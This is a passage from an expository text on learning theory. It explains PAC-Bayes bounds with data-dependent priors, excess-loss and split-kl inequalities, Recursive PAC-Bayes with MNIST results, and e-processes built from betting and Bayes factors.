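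The step that changes the order of the two averages fails if the prior depends on the sample, and the resulting bound can be far below the true loss. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, so every rule has an expected loss of 0.5. The rules are all the ways of labelling a huge set of possible inputs, with a uniform prior. A learner memorizes 1,000 labels and guesses at random on every other input, which means its posterior is uniform over the rules that fit the sample. Only one rule in 2^1000 fits, so the KL divergence is 1,000 ln 2, or about 693. The empirical loss is zero, and at 95% confidence the bound is 0.504, just above the true loss. If the learner then uses this posterior as the prior, the KL divergence drops to zero and the formula gives 0.007, although the true loss is still 0.5.

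### Spending data on a better prior

Neural network priors chosen without data tend to be poor. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, explain that the KL term is typically the largest part of the PAC-Bayes bound because such a prior rarely resembles a posterior that fits the data well. The PAC-Bayes theorem allows the prior to depend on the data-generating distribution but not on the sample. However, *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2020) shows that even full knowledge of that distribution may not be enough for a tight bound, because different samples can lead the learner to very different posteriors and no single prior is close to all of them. Conditioning the prior on some early data narrows the range of posteriors it has to match.

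Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2006), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, therefore split the sample, learning a prior from one part and computing the bound on the other. The prior is independent of the second part, so the theorem applies unchanged, with n now the size of that part. For support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, their bound was tighter than the original one. But Wu and colleagues report that in many cases an uninformed prior, with all the data used to compute the bound, did better.

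For example, suppose the chosen rule has an empirical loss of 0.10, the posterior puts all its mass on that rule, and we want 95% confidence. With 1,000 points and a prior mass of 1/1000 on the rule, the KL term is 6.91 and ln(2√n/δ) is 7.14. Their sum divided by 1,000 is 0.0141, which gives a bound of 0.158. If we instead use 500 of the points to raise the prior mass to 1/2, the KL term falls to 0.69. But the new sum, 7.49, is divided by only the remaining 500 points, so the bound is 0.160, slightly looser than before despite the much better prior.

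| Prior mass on the chosen rule | Points left for the bound | KL term | Bound on the expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.158 |
| 1/2 | 500 | 0.7 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0.157 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.172 |

Using half the data to build the prior lowers the bound only if the sum of the two terms falls by more than half. Here the new prior would need about 80% of its mass on the right rule just to match the bound without splitting, and putting all its mass there would lower the bound only to 0.157. With a million rules to start from, splitting clearly helps, lowering the bound from 0.172 to 0.160. Neural networks are closer to the million-rule case.

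The term ln(2√n) partly explains the result, because it is larger per point after the split. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, regard it as slack and remove it for uniform priors, where their bounds reduce to a classical one for selecting a single rule. Without the term, the first two rows of the table would be 0.147 and 0.140, and the split would help slightly. This difference is too small to be a reason for or against splitting in general.

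Wu and colleagues compared uninformed and data-informed priors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The uninformed prior gave a bound of 0.457. Building the prior from half the images tightened the bound to 0.408 but raised the predictor's error rate on new images from 34% to 37%.

### Measuring only the improvement over a reference rule

In the small example, an easier way to use the second 500 points is to test a single rule chosen with the first 500. The test points aren't used to choose the rule, so the bound needs neither the KL term nor the ln(2√n) term. With an empirical loss of 0.10, the bound is 0.136, lower than any in the table. But the second half of the data then contributes nothing to learning.

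The excess-loss method combines this test with further learning. Let h* be a reference rule learned from the first part of the data. The loss of the posterior splits into

E_ρ[L(h)] = E_ρ[L(h) − L(h*)] + L(h*)

The last term concerns a single rule, so the analyst can bound it by testing that rule on the second part of the data. Only the difference, called the excess loss, needs a PAC-Bayes bound. On each data point, the excess loss is 1 if the new rule errs and h* does not, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. When the two rules make mostly the same mistakes, the excess loss is nearly always 0, so its variance is small and its average is easy to estimate. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound cannot exploit the small variance, so the method needs a different inequality.

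Wu and colleagues give this simplified version, and credit the idea to Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*. The original uses each half of the data in turn. It compares the final predictor, learned from all the points, on each half with a reference rule learned from the other half. Leaving out constants, the gap between expected and empirical loss is at most

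√( V (KL₁ + KL₂ + c) / n ) + (KL₁ + KL₂ + c) / n + √( V′ c / n )

KL₁ and KL₂ are the divergences from priors built on the first and second halves, and c depends on the confidence level and only very weakly on n. V is the average squared excess loss, and V′ is roughly the empirical loss of the reference rules. Standard bounds use the predictor's empirical loss in place of V. If the predictor errs on 10% of the points, but only 2% of the points are ones where either it or the reference rule is right and the other is wrong, the first term is smaller than in standard bounds by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The last term accounts for testing the reference rules and does not grow with the complexity of what the learner selects.

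Two KL terms divided by n add about as much to the bound as one divided by n/2, so this version does not recover the data used to build the prior, even though its divisor is n. The benefit of the symmetry is that the final predictor is based on all the points.

Mhammedi and colleagues tested the bound with logistic regression on eight standard data sets. On the largest, with 24,130 training points, the test error was 0.168. The new bound was 0.195, compared with 0.234 for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with an uninformed prior. On the two smallest data sets, the new bound was the higher of the two, at 0.521 compared with 0.411 for the set with 244 points, because rules learned from such small halves of the data can differ a lot from the rule learned from all the data. Only the new bound used informed priors in this comparison, and Mhammedi and colleagues found that such priors also substantially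 improve other bounds when the learning method is stable. The MNIST experiment by Wu and colleagues separates the effect of a reference rule from that of an informed prior. Adding a reference rule to the informed prior lowered the bound from 0.408 to 0.192 and the test error from 37% to 15%.

*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) applies the same cross-over to majority votes. The learner trains a separate set of classifiers on each part of the data, and the bound uses each set's errors on the part it was not trained on.

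Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, raise the more basic objection that splitting the data leaves the first stage of learning unexplained. A valid bound on the second part of the data does not show why the prior avoided overfitting the first part. In deep networks, the posterior also tends to stay close to the learned prior, so the bound is little more than a held-out test of the prior. This matters to someone who wants to understand why learning works, but a held-out test is enough for someone who only needs a valid limit on the error rate.

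### Priors that have barely seen the data

Other methods build the prior without setting data aside. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) considers an "expectation prior" that needs no separate data set. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2013) used a prior that favours rules with a low *true* loss. Nobody can compute this prior, but they could still limit its KL divergence from a posterior that favours rules with a low empirical loss. Dziugaite and Roy point out that this limit is the same for every data distribution, so it has to be large enough for the worst one. Neural networks can overfit badly when the labels are random, and an error bound that covers this case is useless for real labels, where they do not overfit this way.

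Dziugaite and Roy instead let the prior use the whole sample, but only in a way that hardly depends on any single point. They borrowed the condition from differential privacy, a theory for protecting personal data. A randomized method is ε-differentially private if replacing one data point changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. If such a method chooses the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ

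kl( E_ρ[L̂(h)] ‖ E_ρ[L(h)] ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n + ε²/2 + ε √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) )

The bound includes the last two terms because the prior depends on the data. In the example with 1,000 points, if a private method could raise the prior mass on the chosen rule to 1/2, the bound would be 0.153 with ε = 0.05, slightly better than without an informed prior, but 0.167 with ε = 0.1.

It is hard to reach that mass with so little dependence on the data. A standard private method draws a rule with probability proportional to e^(−εnL̂(h)/2). With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 points, a rule with a loss of 0.10 is only 12 times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 0.20. If the other 999 rules all had a loss of 0.20, the method would draw the good one about 1% of the time. With 60,000 points, even ε = 0.01 would make the good rule e^30 times as likely as each of the others, and the penalty for looking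 at the data would be close to zero.

Drawing exactly from this distribution is infeasible for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy proved that a prior close enough to a private one also works, and approximated it with a noisy form of gradient descent. Lampert and colleagues object that the guarantee does not formally cover the approximation used in practice. Their own bounds apply to DP-SGD, a widely used private training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise at every step. They calculate how much information the trained prior can carry about its data and add that amount to the KL term. On MNIST, with a network of 1.2 million weights, the bound was 0.233, compared with 0.325 for a prior chosen without data. The noise raised the predictor's empirical loss from 0.104 to 0.144, but the KL term fell enough to lower the bound overall.

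For a model with 13 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the data-free prior gave no meaningful error bound, while the private prior gave a bound of 0.757. That is better than the 0.9 error rate of random guessing, but still far from a useful guarantee. Lampert and colleagues warn against reading their results as a guide for practitioners.

### What is lost when the posterior becomes the next prior

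Sample splitting already updates the prior once, since what the learner finds in the first part of the data becomes the prior for the second. The learner can repeat this step as new batches arrive. Each bound is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, because every prior comes only from earlier data. But n is only the size of the latest batch, so the formula leaves out the number of samples used to build the prior.

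Suppose one analyst has 100 data points and another has 100,000. Both start with a mass of 1/1000 on the same rule, observe that its loss on their data is 0.10, and pass on a prior with a mass of 1/2 on that rule. Each then receives 500 new points, on which the rule's loss is again 0.10.

| Points behind the prior | Bound for the rule from those points | Bound from the new prior and the next 500 points |
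| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.313 | 0.160 |
| 100,000 | 0.106 | 0.160 |

The update helps the first analyst but leaves the second with a weaker guarantee than before, despite the additional data. The second analyst could keep reporting the old bound, but then the 500 new points would not improve it.

A more concentrated prior solved this problem in the Bayesian coin example, but it cannot do so here. At best it reduces the KL term to zero, which leaves a bound of 0.157 for 500 points at this loss. After a hundred batches of 500, the learner has processed 50,000 points, but the bound still cannot fall below 0.157.

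The analyst can restore the full sample size by keeping the original prior and putting all the data into one bound. But this gives up the better prior, so the bound again grows with the posterior's whole distance from the original one. With a thousand rules this loosens the bound only a little, but with a neural network it may make the bound useless. Bayesian updating never requires a choice between the full sample and the better prior. Wu and colleagues proposed Recursive PAC-Bayes to remove that choice from the frequentist bound too, by keeping a separate bound on the loss of each old prior.

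## Replace the prior repeatedly without discarding earlier evidence

The analyst with 100,000 points lost a good bound by passing on only a prior. Recursive PAC-Bayes (Wu et al., NeurIPS 2024) reuses the old bound. When a new batch arrives, the learner bounds only how the new predictor compares with the old one, then adds a share of the old predictor's bound.

### Split the loss into a new part and an old part

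Suppose the data come in T batches. The learner starts with a distribution π₀ chosen without data, and after batch t holds a distribution π_t, which is the prior for the next batch. Write L_t for the expected loss of the randomized predictor π_t. For any number γ_t,

L_t = (L_t − γ_t L_{t−1}) + γ_t L_{t−1}

The equation holds because it subtracts and adds the same quantity. The bracket is an excess loss, with the old predictor's loss, scaled down by γ_t, as the reference. The last term contains L_{t−1}, which is the same kind of quantity as L_t, so the learner can split it in the same way one step further back. With three batches this gives

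L₃ = (L₃ − γ₃L₂) + γ₃(L₂ − γ₂L₁) + γ₃γ₂L₁

The excess-loss method of Mhammedi and colleagues compared the new predictor with a single rule, and the bound on that rule could not use the data from which the rule was built. Here the reference is a randomized predictor, which is itself a posterior relative to an earlier prior. A PAC-Bayes bound on a posterior can use the data used to fit it, because the KL term accounts for the fitting. The bound on L₁ can therefore use every point in all three batches.

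The factor γ_t sets how much the new bound relies on the old one. When γ_t is 0, the old bound drops out, leaving an ordinary bound with a data-informed prior. When it is 1, the learner carries the whole old bound forward, and the uncertainty of every round adds up. Wu and colleagues used γ_t = 1/2 throughout.

### Which batches may build and test each distribution

Each distribution π_t may depend on batches 1 to t, and the learner computes its bound on batches t to T. For example, one of the experiments by Wu and colleagues divides 60,000 points into batches of 7,500, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000:

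| Distribution | Batches that may shape it | Batches in its bound | Points in its bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π₁ | 1 | 1 to 4 | 60,000 |
| π₂ | 1 and 2 | 2 to 4 | 52,500 |
| π₃ | 1 to 3 | 3 and 4 | 45,000 |
| π₄ | 1 to 4 | 4 | 30,000 |

Batch 2 appears in both columns for π₂. This is allowed because π₁, the prior for that step, does not depend on batch 2 or any later batch. A PAC-Bayes posterior may depend on all the data in its bound but does not have to, so π₂ can be built without batches 3 and 4 even though its bound uses them. Because π₂ does not depend on those batches, it is a valid prior for batch 3.

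The factor γ_t may depend only on batches 1 to t − 1. If the learner tuned it on batch t, the measured excess loss would be a biased estimate of the true excess loss. To use batch t in choosing γ_t, the learner can list several values in advance, divide the allowed error probability among them, and choose the value that gives the lowest bound. Dividing the probability equally among ten values adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to the KL term.

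### Bound an excess loss without exaggerating its variance

On a single data point, the excess loss takes one of four values. With γ = 1/2, they are:

| New predictor | Old predictor | Excess loss | Share of points in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | −1/2 | 3% |
| Right | Right | 0 | 87% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/2 | 8% |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2% |

The last column is an invented example in which the new predictor errs on 10% of the points and the old one on 11%. The average excess loss is 0.045.

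The PAC-Bayes-kl bound applies to losses between 0 and 1. If we shift and rescale the four values to fit this range, the average becomes 0.363. The bound depends on the losses only through this average, so it must also hold for the most variable loss with the same average, which is always either 0 or 1. The true variance in the example is less than a tenth of that loss's variance. With 30,000 points and a KL term and logarithm that add up to 30, the bound on the excess loss is 0.078.

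The *split-kl* inequality avoids this waste by splitting the excess loss into yes-or-no questions, for which the kl bound is tight. Wu and colleagues compare the split to a progress bar whose segments light up one after another. Starting from −1/2, the excess loss gains 1/2 if it is at least 0, another 1/2 if it is at least 1/2, and another 1/2 if it is 1. In the example, the shares of points that pass these thresholds are 97%, 10% and 2%. The kl bound gives upper limits of 97.7%, 11.4% and 2.7%, so the excess loss is at most

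−0.5 + 0.5 × (0.977 + 0.114 + 0.027) = 0.059

The margin above the observed average fell from 0.033 to 0.014. Wu and Seldin's earlier version of the inequality, from 2022, was tight only for losses with up to three values. Wu and colleagues extended it to any finite number of values because scaling by γ creates a fourth value. For losses that vary continuously, they suggest a Bernstein-type inequality, which also accounts for the variance.

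The old predictor is also random, so the learner draws one rule from π_{t−1} for each data point, compares the new predictor with that rule, and treats the draw as part of the data point.

### The theorem and the procedure

Write kl⁻¹(q, c) for the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most c. Let n be the total number of points and n_t the number in batches t to T. With probability at least 1 − δ, L_t ≤ B_t for every round t and every π_t that follows the rules above, where

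B₁ = kl⁻¹( E_π₁[L̂(h)], (KL(π₁‖π₀) + ln(2T√n/δ)) / n )

and, for every later round,

B_t = D_t + γ_t B_{t−1}

D_t = −γ_t + Σ_j w_j kl⁻¹( q_j, (KL(π_t‖π_{t−1}) + ln(6T√n_t/δ)) / n_t )

D_t is the split-kl bound on the excess loss. In its three-term sum, the q_j are the observed shares of points with an excess loss of at least 0, at least 1 − γ_t, and exactly 1. The w_j are the gaps between neighbouring values of the excess loss, which are γ_t, 1 − γ_t and γ_t in order. B_{t−1} is the bound for the specific distribution that the learner passed on from the previous step.

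The proof starts from T bounds that each fail with probability at most δ/T, so all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, L₁ is at most B₁, and adding the bounds according to the decomposition gives the result for each later round. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls the general theorem a shell because it works with any valid bounds on the first loss and on the excess losses.

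The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose π₀, δ, the batches and the rule for setting γ before using the data.
2. Build π₁ from batch 1 by minimizing B₁, with the losses measured on that batch only.
3. For each later batch t, draw rules from π_{t−1}, measure the excess losses on batch t, and build π_t by minimizing D_t.
4. When all the batches are in, measure each distribution's losses again on every batch from its own onward.
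5. Compute B₁ and the D_t from these losses, and combine them into B_T.

In steps 2 and 3, the learner already divides by the number of points that will be available in step 4. This makes a large difference early on. In the eight-round MNIST experiment described below, the second batch had only 469 images, and π₂ had a KL divergence of about 1,850 from π₁. Dividing this by 469 gives almost 4, which would make the bound useless, while dividing it by the 59,500 images in batches 2 to 8 gives 0.031. With the larger divisor, π_t may fit batch t too closely and do worse on later batches. According to the textbook, either divisor gives a valid result in the end, but the larger one usually works better in practice.

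### Results on digits and clothing

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset with as many images, showing ten classes of clothing. All the distributions were normal and defined over the weights of a neural network. They trained with smooth substitutes for the error count but computed the final bounds from actual errors. These bounds hold with a probability of at least 96.5%.

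The runs with 2, 4, 6 and 8 rounds used geometric splits. The last batch always had 30,000 images, and each earlier batch was half the size of the next, except that the first two were the same size. The first three methods in the table are the baselines from the previous section. All figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
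| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Informed prior | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Informed prior and reference rule | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 rounds | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 rounds | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 6 rounds | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.255 |
| Recursive, 8 rounds | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

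With eight rounds, the recursive method had the lowest bound and the lowest test error on each data set. With two rounds, its predictor was already better than any baseline, but its bound was much looser than the best bound. On MNIST, the bound on π₁ was 0.370, and the final bound included half of that.

Most of the improvement comes from the recursive method learning a better predictor. On MNIST, it bounds the predictor's error less tightly, with an eight-round bound 0.061 above the test error, compared with 0.041 for the bound with a reference rule.

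The reference rule in the third row, an ordinary network trained on half the images and tested on the other half, had an error bound of 0.029 on MNIST and 0.145 on Fashion-MNIST, far below the bounds of all the randomized predictors. That network is the better choice for someone who only needs a certified classifier. We can learn from the experiments about ways to get a PAC-Bayes bound, which is most useful when there are too few data to set some aside for a test.

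### Why the bound levels off

With γ = 1/2, each round halves the old bound and adds a new excess term. In the eight-round MNIST run, the second bound was 0.114 + 0.612/2, or about 0.42, the third was 0.125 + 0.421/2, and so on:

| Round | Images in the bound (rounded) | Excess term D_t | Bound B_t | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60,000 | – | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| 2 | 59,500 | 0.114 | 0.421 | 0.215 |
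| 3 | 59,100 | 0.125 | 0.336 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 58,100 | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 56,300 | 0.083 | 0.217 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 52,500 | 0.076 | 0.185 | 0.104 |
| 7 | 45,000 | 0.073 | 0.166 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 30,000 | 0.074 | 0.158 | 0.097 |

The poor start hardly matters by the end, because seven halvings reduce 0.612 to less than 0.005. But the excess terms stop falling after round 7. If they stay at some value D, the bound approaches 2D, the only value that doesn't change when we halve it and add D. With D = 0.074, the limit is 0.148, so further rounds like the last one could lower the bound by only another 0.01.

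The excess term cannot shrink to zero because the reference is only half the old loss. Once the predictor stops improving, the true excess loss is half its expected loss, here about 0.05. The other 0.024 of D is the statistical margin. Doubling D therefore gives the full loss of about 0.10 plus twice the margin. For a general γ, the limit is the loss plus margin/(1 − γ). A larger γ helps only if it shrinks the margin enough to offset the smaller divisor.

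Carrying the earlier bound into the last round did not give a tighter bound in these experiments. The seventh distribution was trained without the last 30,000 images, so it can serve as an ordinary data-informed prior for them, which amounts to setting γ to 0 in the last round. The final predictor had a KL divergence of only about 18 from this prior, and its loss on the training images was 0.101. If its loss on the last batch was about the same, the PAC-Bayes-kl formula, with Wu and colleagues' allowance for estimating losses from random draws, gives a bound of about 0.12, compared with the reported 0.158. For Fashion-MNIST, the figures are about 0.20 and 0.242. The same calculation reproduces the bound of 0.408 for the informed-prior baseline, so the formula is probably not the source of the difference.

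The eight rounds still helped, because they produced a much better prior than a single split did. But adding up the bounds with γ = 1/2 made the final guarantee looser than it had to be. Wu and colleagues mention that there is a lot of room to experiment with γ. Trying several candidate values, including 0, would have found the tighter bound.

### How much of the earlier evidence survives

In their paper's title, Wu and colleagues describe sequential prior updates "with no information loss". They mean that the bound on each old distribution uses all the data from its own batch onward, so the evidence behind a prior counts in the next bound. They write that the work "closes a long-standing gap between Bayesian and Frequentist learning".

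The two analysts from the end of the previous section show that this is a real change. They had 100 and 100,000 points, and each then received 500 more. To simplify, suppose that both always keep the same rule, with a loss of 0.10 on every batch, and that both distributions put all their mass on it. The excess loss is then 0 on most points and 1 − γ on the rest. The theorem, with two rounds and 95% confidence, gives these bounds:

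| γ | 100 points, then 500 | 100,000 points, then 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 1/2 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.123 |

With γ = 0, the two analysts get the same bound, as they did before. With a larger γ, the analyst with more data behind the prior gets a lower bound. That analyst should choose γ close to 1, and the one with 100 points should choose 0. Both can decide this before the new batch arrives, because they already know how much old data they have. Here the analysts have to choose how much weight to give the old data, whereas in the Bayesian coin example the sum of the Beta parameters gave those data their proper weight automatically.

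But the best bound in the right-hand column, 0.123, is still worse than the 0.106 that the second analyst had before the new points arrived, because the newest excess term is estimated from the newest batch alone. Even when the new and old predictors agree on all 500 points, they might disagree on others, and 500 points can only rule out disagreement rates above about 1.7%. The analyst must add this 1.7% to the old bound, so a new predictor gets a better guarantee than the old one only if its measured improvement is larger than this margin.

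The old predictor's bound still uses all 100,500 points and stays at 0.106, so an analyst who decides not to update loses nothing. This suggests a more exact claim, that the method preserves the evidence about each old predictor, but that evidence about the latest change comes only from data not used to build the prior.

A Bayesian posterior does not have this limit. When a model assigns a probability to every data point under each parameter value, the old data still help determine the posterior probability of every value, including those that look better only after the new batch. A Bayesian who moves from one value to another therefore uses all the old data to compare them. A PAC-Bayes learner could do this only by going back to π₀ and giving up the better prior.

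### A long run of small batches

The geometric split in the experiments reserves half the data for the last round. When data arrive in a stream, the learner may not be able to do this. Wu and colleagues leave batches whose timing the learner doesn't control to later work, but the theorem already shows what to expect.

Suppose an analyst chooses a rule from 1,000 equally weighted ones at the start, then receives 100 batches of 500 points and updates after each batch. The rule and its loss of 0.10 stay the same throughout. At the end, the last excess term is estimated from 500 points, the one before it from 1,000, and so on. The table gives the final upper limit on the loss at 95% confidence.

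| How the analyst uses the 50,000 points | Upper limit on the loss |
| --- | --- |
| 100 equal batches, γ = 0 | 0.180 |
| 100 equal batches, γ = 1/2 | 0.181 |
| 100 equal batches, γ = 0.9 | 0.193 |
| 8 batches in a geometric split, γ = 1/2 | 0.109 |
| A single PAC-Bayes bound with the original prior | 0.108 |
| A Bayesian posterior for the rule's loss, flat prior | 0.102 |

With equal batches, the recursion does not help. A small γ makes the bound depend mainly on the last 500 points, while a large γ uses the older evidence but also adds up the margins from many rounds. The limit for γ = 0 is higher than the 0.157 obtainable from a single batch of 500, because the analyst has divided the error probability among 100 bounds.

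The Bayesian limit is the same whether the points arrive in one batch or a hundred. It is also slightly lower, partly because it doesn't account for the rule being selected from 1,000 rules. A posterior over all the rules would account for this through its prior, but the adjustment would be right on average only if the prior were right.

The geometric split avoids most of the damage, and an analyst can often imitate it in a stream. If data arrive 500 points at a time, the analyst doesn't have to replace the prior after every batch. If the analyst waits until there are as many new points as old ones, the updates come after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 points, and so on. Right after each update, the newest excess term is based on half of all the data. The drawback is that the analyst must keep using the old predictor for longer and longer periods, which matters little if it is already good but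 may be serious if a much better one is available.

The theorem covers all T rounds at once, but only if the analyst fixes T and the batch sizes in advance and computes the bounds together at the end. If the analyst instead publishes a new bound after each update, each report has its own chance of error, and the total must not exceed δ. One solution is to allow the k-th report an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), since these add up to at most δ for any number of reports.

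### What the learner has to store

A Bayesian can discard each batch and keep one posterior, but a learner who uses the recursion has to keep every distribution in the sequence, because each new batch improves the bounds on all the earlier distributions. The learner can still discard a batch after evaluating each distribution on it, since running counts are enough to update the q_j. With 100 batches, keeping all the bounds up to date takes 5,050 evaluations of a distribution on a batch, compared with 100 if the learner evaluates each distribution only on its own batch.

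In practice, this burden can be much smaller. With γ = 1/2, a distribution from ten rounds ago contributes less than a thousandth of its bound to the current bound. Since a loss cannot exceed 1, the learner could discard that distribution and use 1 as its bound, which would loosen the final bound by at most 0.001. For neural networks, Wu and colleagues report that the recursion adds little computing time and that the total is comparable to training on all the data at once. For methods whose training time grows faster than the sample size, such as support vector machines with kernels, they note that several small training runs may even take less computing time than one large run.

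### Robot controllers and dependent data

The theorem assumes that the data are i.i.d. (independent and all from the same distribution). If the pictures, patients or users change over time, the old bound no longer applies to the old predictor's loss on new cases, and halving it does not make it valid. Bayesian updating also goes wrong if the model leaves out such a change. However, the analyst can include the change in the likelihood, while the recursion has no corresponding way to account for it.

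Independence is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error a rule for choosing actions, called a policy. In 2025, researchers adapted Recursive PAC-Bayes to policies of the kind used to control robots. The policies were trained with actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The researchers bounded a trained policy's performance using a small number of fresh trials instead of its training data, and divided these trials into portions for the recursion. The bounds were tight and predicted performance on new trials well.

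This design treats each whole trial as one data point, because separate trials with the same policy can be independent even though each movement within a trial depends on the last. The certificate applies only to new trials under the same conditions, so a robot tested on a flat floor has no guarantee on gravel. The certificate also requires fresh trials after training, which may be slow or expensive on a physical robot.

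Using the individual steps of a trial as data requires a different inequality. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound that depends on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the system's state is nearly independent of its starting state. When the mixing time is longer, each step adds less information and the bound is looser. The paper's algorithm computes the bound periodically during training and uses it to guide exploration. The bound stayed informative on several simulated control tasks.

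Zitouni and colleagues do not use the recursion, but the general theorem accepts any valid bound on the excess losses, so it could perhaps be combined with the recursion. The main difficulty would be the prior. The two halves of a trial are not independent, so if the learner builds the prior from the first half and tests it on the second, the argument that lets each posterior become the next prior fails. Using separate trials for each batch would avoid this.

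Other PAC-Bayes bounds for streams do not require the data to be independent, but they bound different quantities. For example, *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, by Haddouche and Guedj, bounds a form of regret, which compares a learner's total loss over the stream with a competitor's. Wu and colleagues note that a later method by the same researchers does replace its priors in sequence, but that its bound covers an equal mixture of all the posteriors so far. The learner would have to keep using that mixture, including the early, poor posteriors, to benefit from the guarantee.

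## Keep a guarantee valid at every moment as data arrive

An *e-process* is a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. Its error guarantee holds whenever the analyst looks and whatever the reason for stopping, so it needs no schedule. By contrast, Recursive PAC-Bayes requires the analyst to fix the number and sizes of the batches in advance, and a group-sequential trial needs a planned maximum size. In one special case the e-process is a Bayes factor, so the analyst can use each posterior as the next prior and still have a frequentist guarantee.

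### Betting against a fair coin

Suppose a gambler doubts that a coin is fair. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each toss, bets a fraction B of the current capital on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies the capital by 1 + B, and tails multiplies it by 1 − B. If the coin is fair, these factors average 1, so the gambler expects no gain, no matter how B depends on the earlier tosses. Turning $1 into $20 would therefore take a lot of luck unless the coin is biased.

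With B = 0.4, the factors are 1.4 and 0.6, the same as in Wald's test of 0.5 against 0.7, so Wald's running likelihood ratio is this gambler's capital. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) gives the link more generally. If an event has probability θ₀ under the null hypothesis, betting a fraction B on it at fair odds amounts to using a likelihood ratio with the rival probability θ₀ + (1 − θ₀)B, so every way of betting implies a rival hypothesis, even if the gambler never states one.

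The payoff of such a game is an e-value. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines it as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. An e-process is a sequence of such statistics that gives an e-value at every stopping time, which is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only the data so far.

A sequence of e-values is not always an e-process. Take a statistic that equals 20 if an ordinary 5% test is significant and 0 otherwise. At a sample size chosen beforehand, its expected value under the null hypothesis is 20 × 5% = 1. But an analyst who tests after each of 100 batches and stops at the first significant result has a 37% chance of ending with 20, so the expected value is 7.4. The gambler's capital avoids this problem because each bet is made with the money left from earlier bets.

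### Why the capital rarely grows large

Let E_t be the gambler's capital after t rounds, and suppose the null hypothesis is true. The gambler quits as soon as the capital reaches 1/α, or after n rounds if it has not done so by then. Quitting is the same as betting nothing in the remaining rounds, so no round raises the expected capital, and it is at most 1 when the gambler quits.

By Markov's inequality, the capital at quitting is 1/α or more with probability at most α. It is that large exactly when it reached 1/α at some point in the n rounds. Since the limit α does not depend on n, it also holds when the game has no end:

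P( E_t ≥ 1/α at some time t ) ≤ α

Jean Ville published this inequality in 1939. It means that an analyst who rejects the null hypothesis only when the e-process reaches 20 has a type I error rate of at most 5%, however many times they check the data. If a trial reaches its planned end with an e-value of 15, the researchers may recruit another hundred patients and continue from 15. An analyst who has to report a p-value can use 1 divided by the largest e-value so far.

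A small e-value is harder to interpret than a large one. Someone who never bets keeps exactly $1 whatever the coin does, so Chugg and colleagues regard e-values in general as evidence against a hypothesis, not for it.

### Updating the prior inside a Bayes factor

A gambler who always bets as if the probability of heads were 0.7 loses nearly everything if the coin favours tails. A prior spreads the capital over many rival values. Write m(x) for the probability of the data averaged over the prior,

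m(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ

The Bayes factor against the single value θ₀ is m(x) / p(x | θ₀). Its expected value under θ₀ is the sum, over all possible data, of p(x | θ₀) × m(x) / p(x | θ₀). The p(x | θ₀) terms cancel, leaving the sum of the probabilities m(x), which is 1. The Bayes factor is therefore an e-value for any proper prior (one whose total probability is 1).

With two independent batches, it splits into

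m(x₁, x₂) / p(x₁, x₂ | θ₀) = [ m(x₁) / p(x₁ | θ₀) ] × [ m(x₂ | x₁) / p(x₂ | θ₀) ]

Here m(x₂ | x₁) averages the likelihood of the second batch over the posterior from the first. Given x₁, the second bracket also has an expected value of 1 under θ₀, so it is a fair bet placed after seeing the first batch. The running Bayes factor is therefore an e-process that includes the update from prior to posterior.

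In the coin example from the beginning, any particular sequence of ten tosses with seven heads has probability 1/1,320 under a flat prior and 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. The Bayes factor against a fair coin after the first batch is therefore 1,024/1,320, or 0.776. The second batch has 12 heads in 20 tosses.

| Prior for the second batch | First batch | Second batch | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
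| Posterior from the first batch, Beta(8, 4) | 0.776 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
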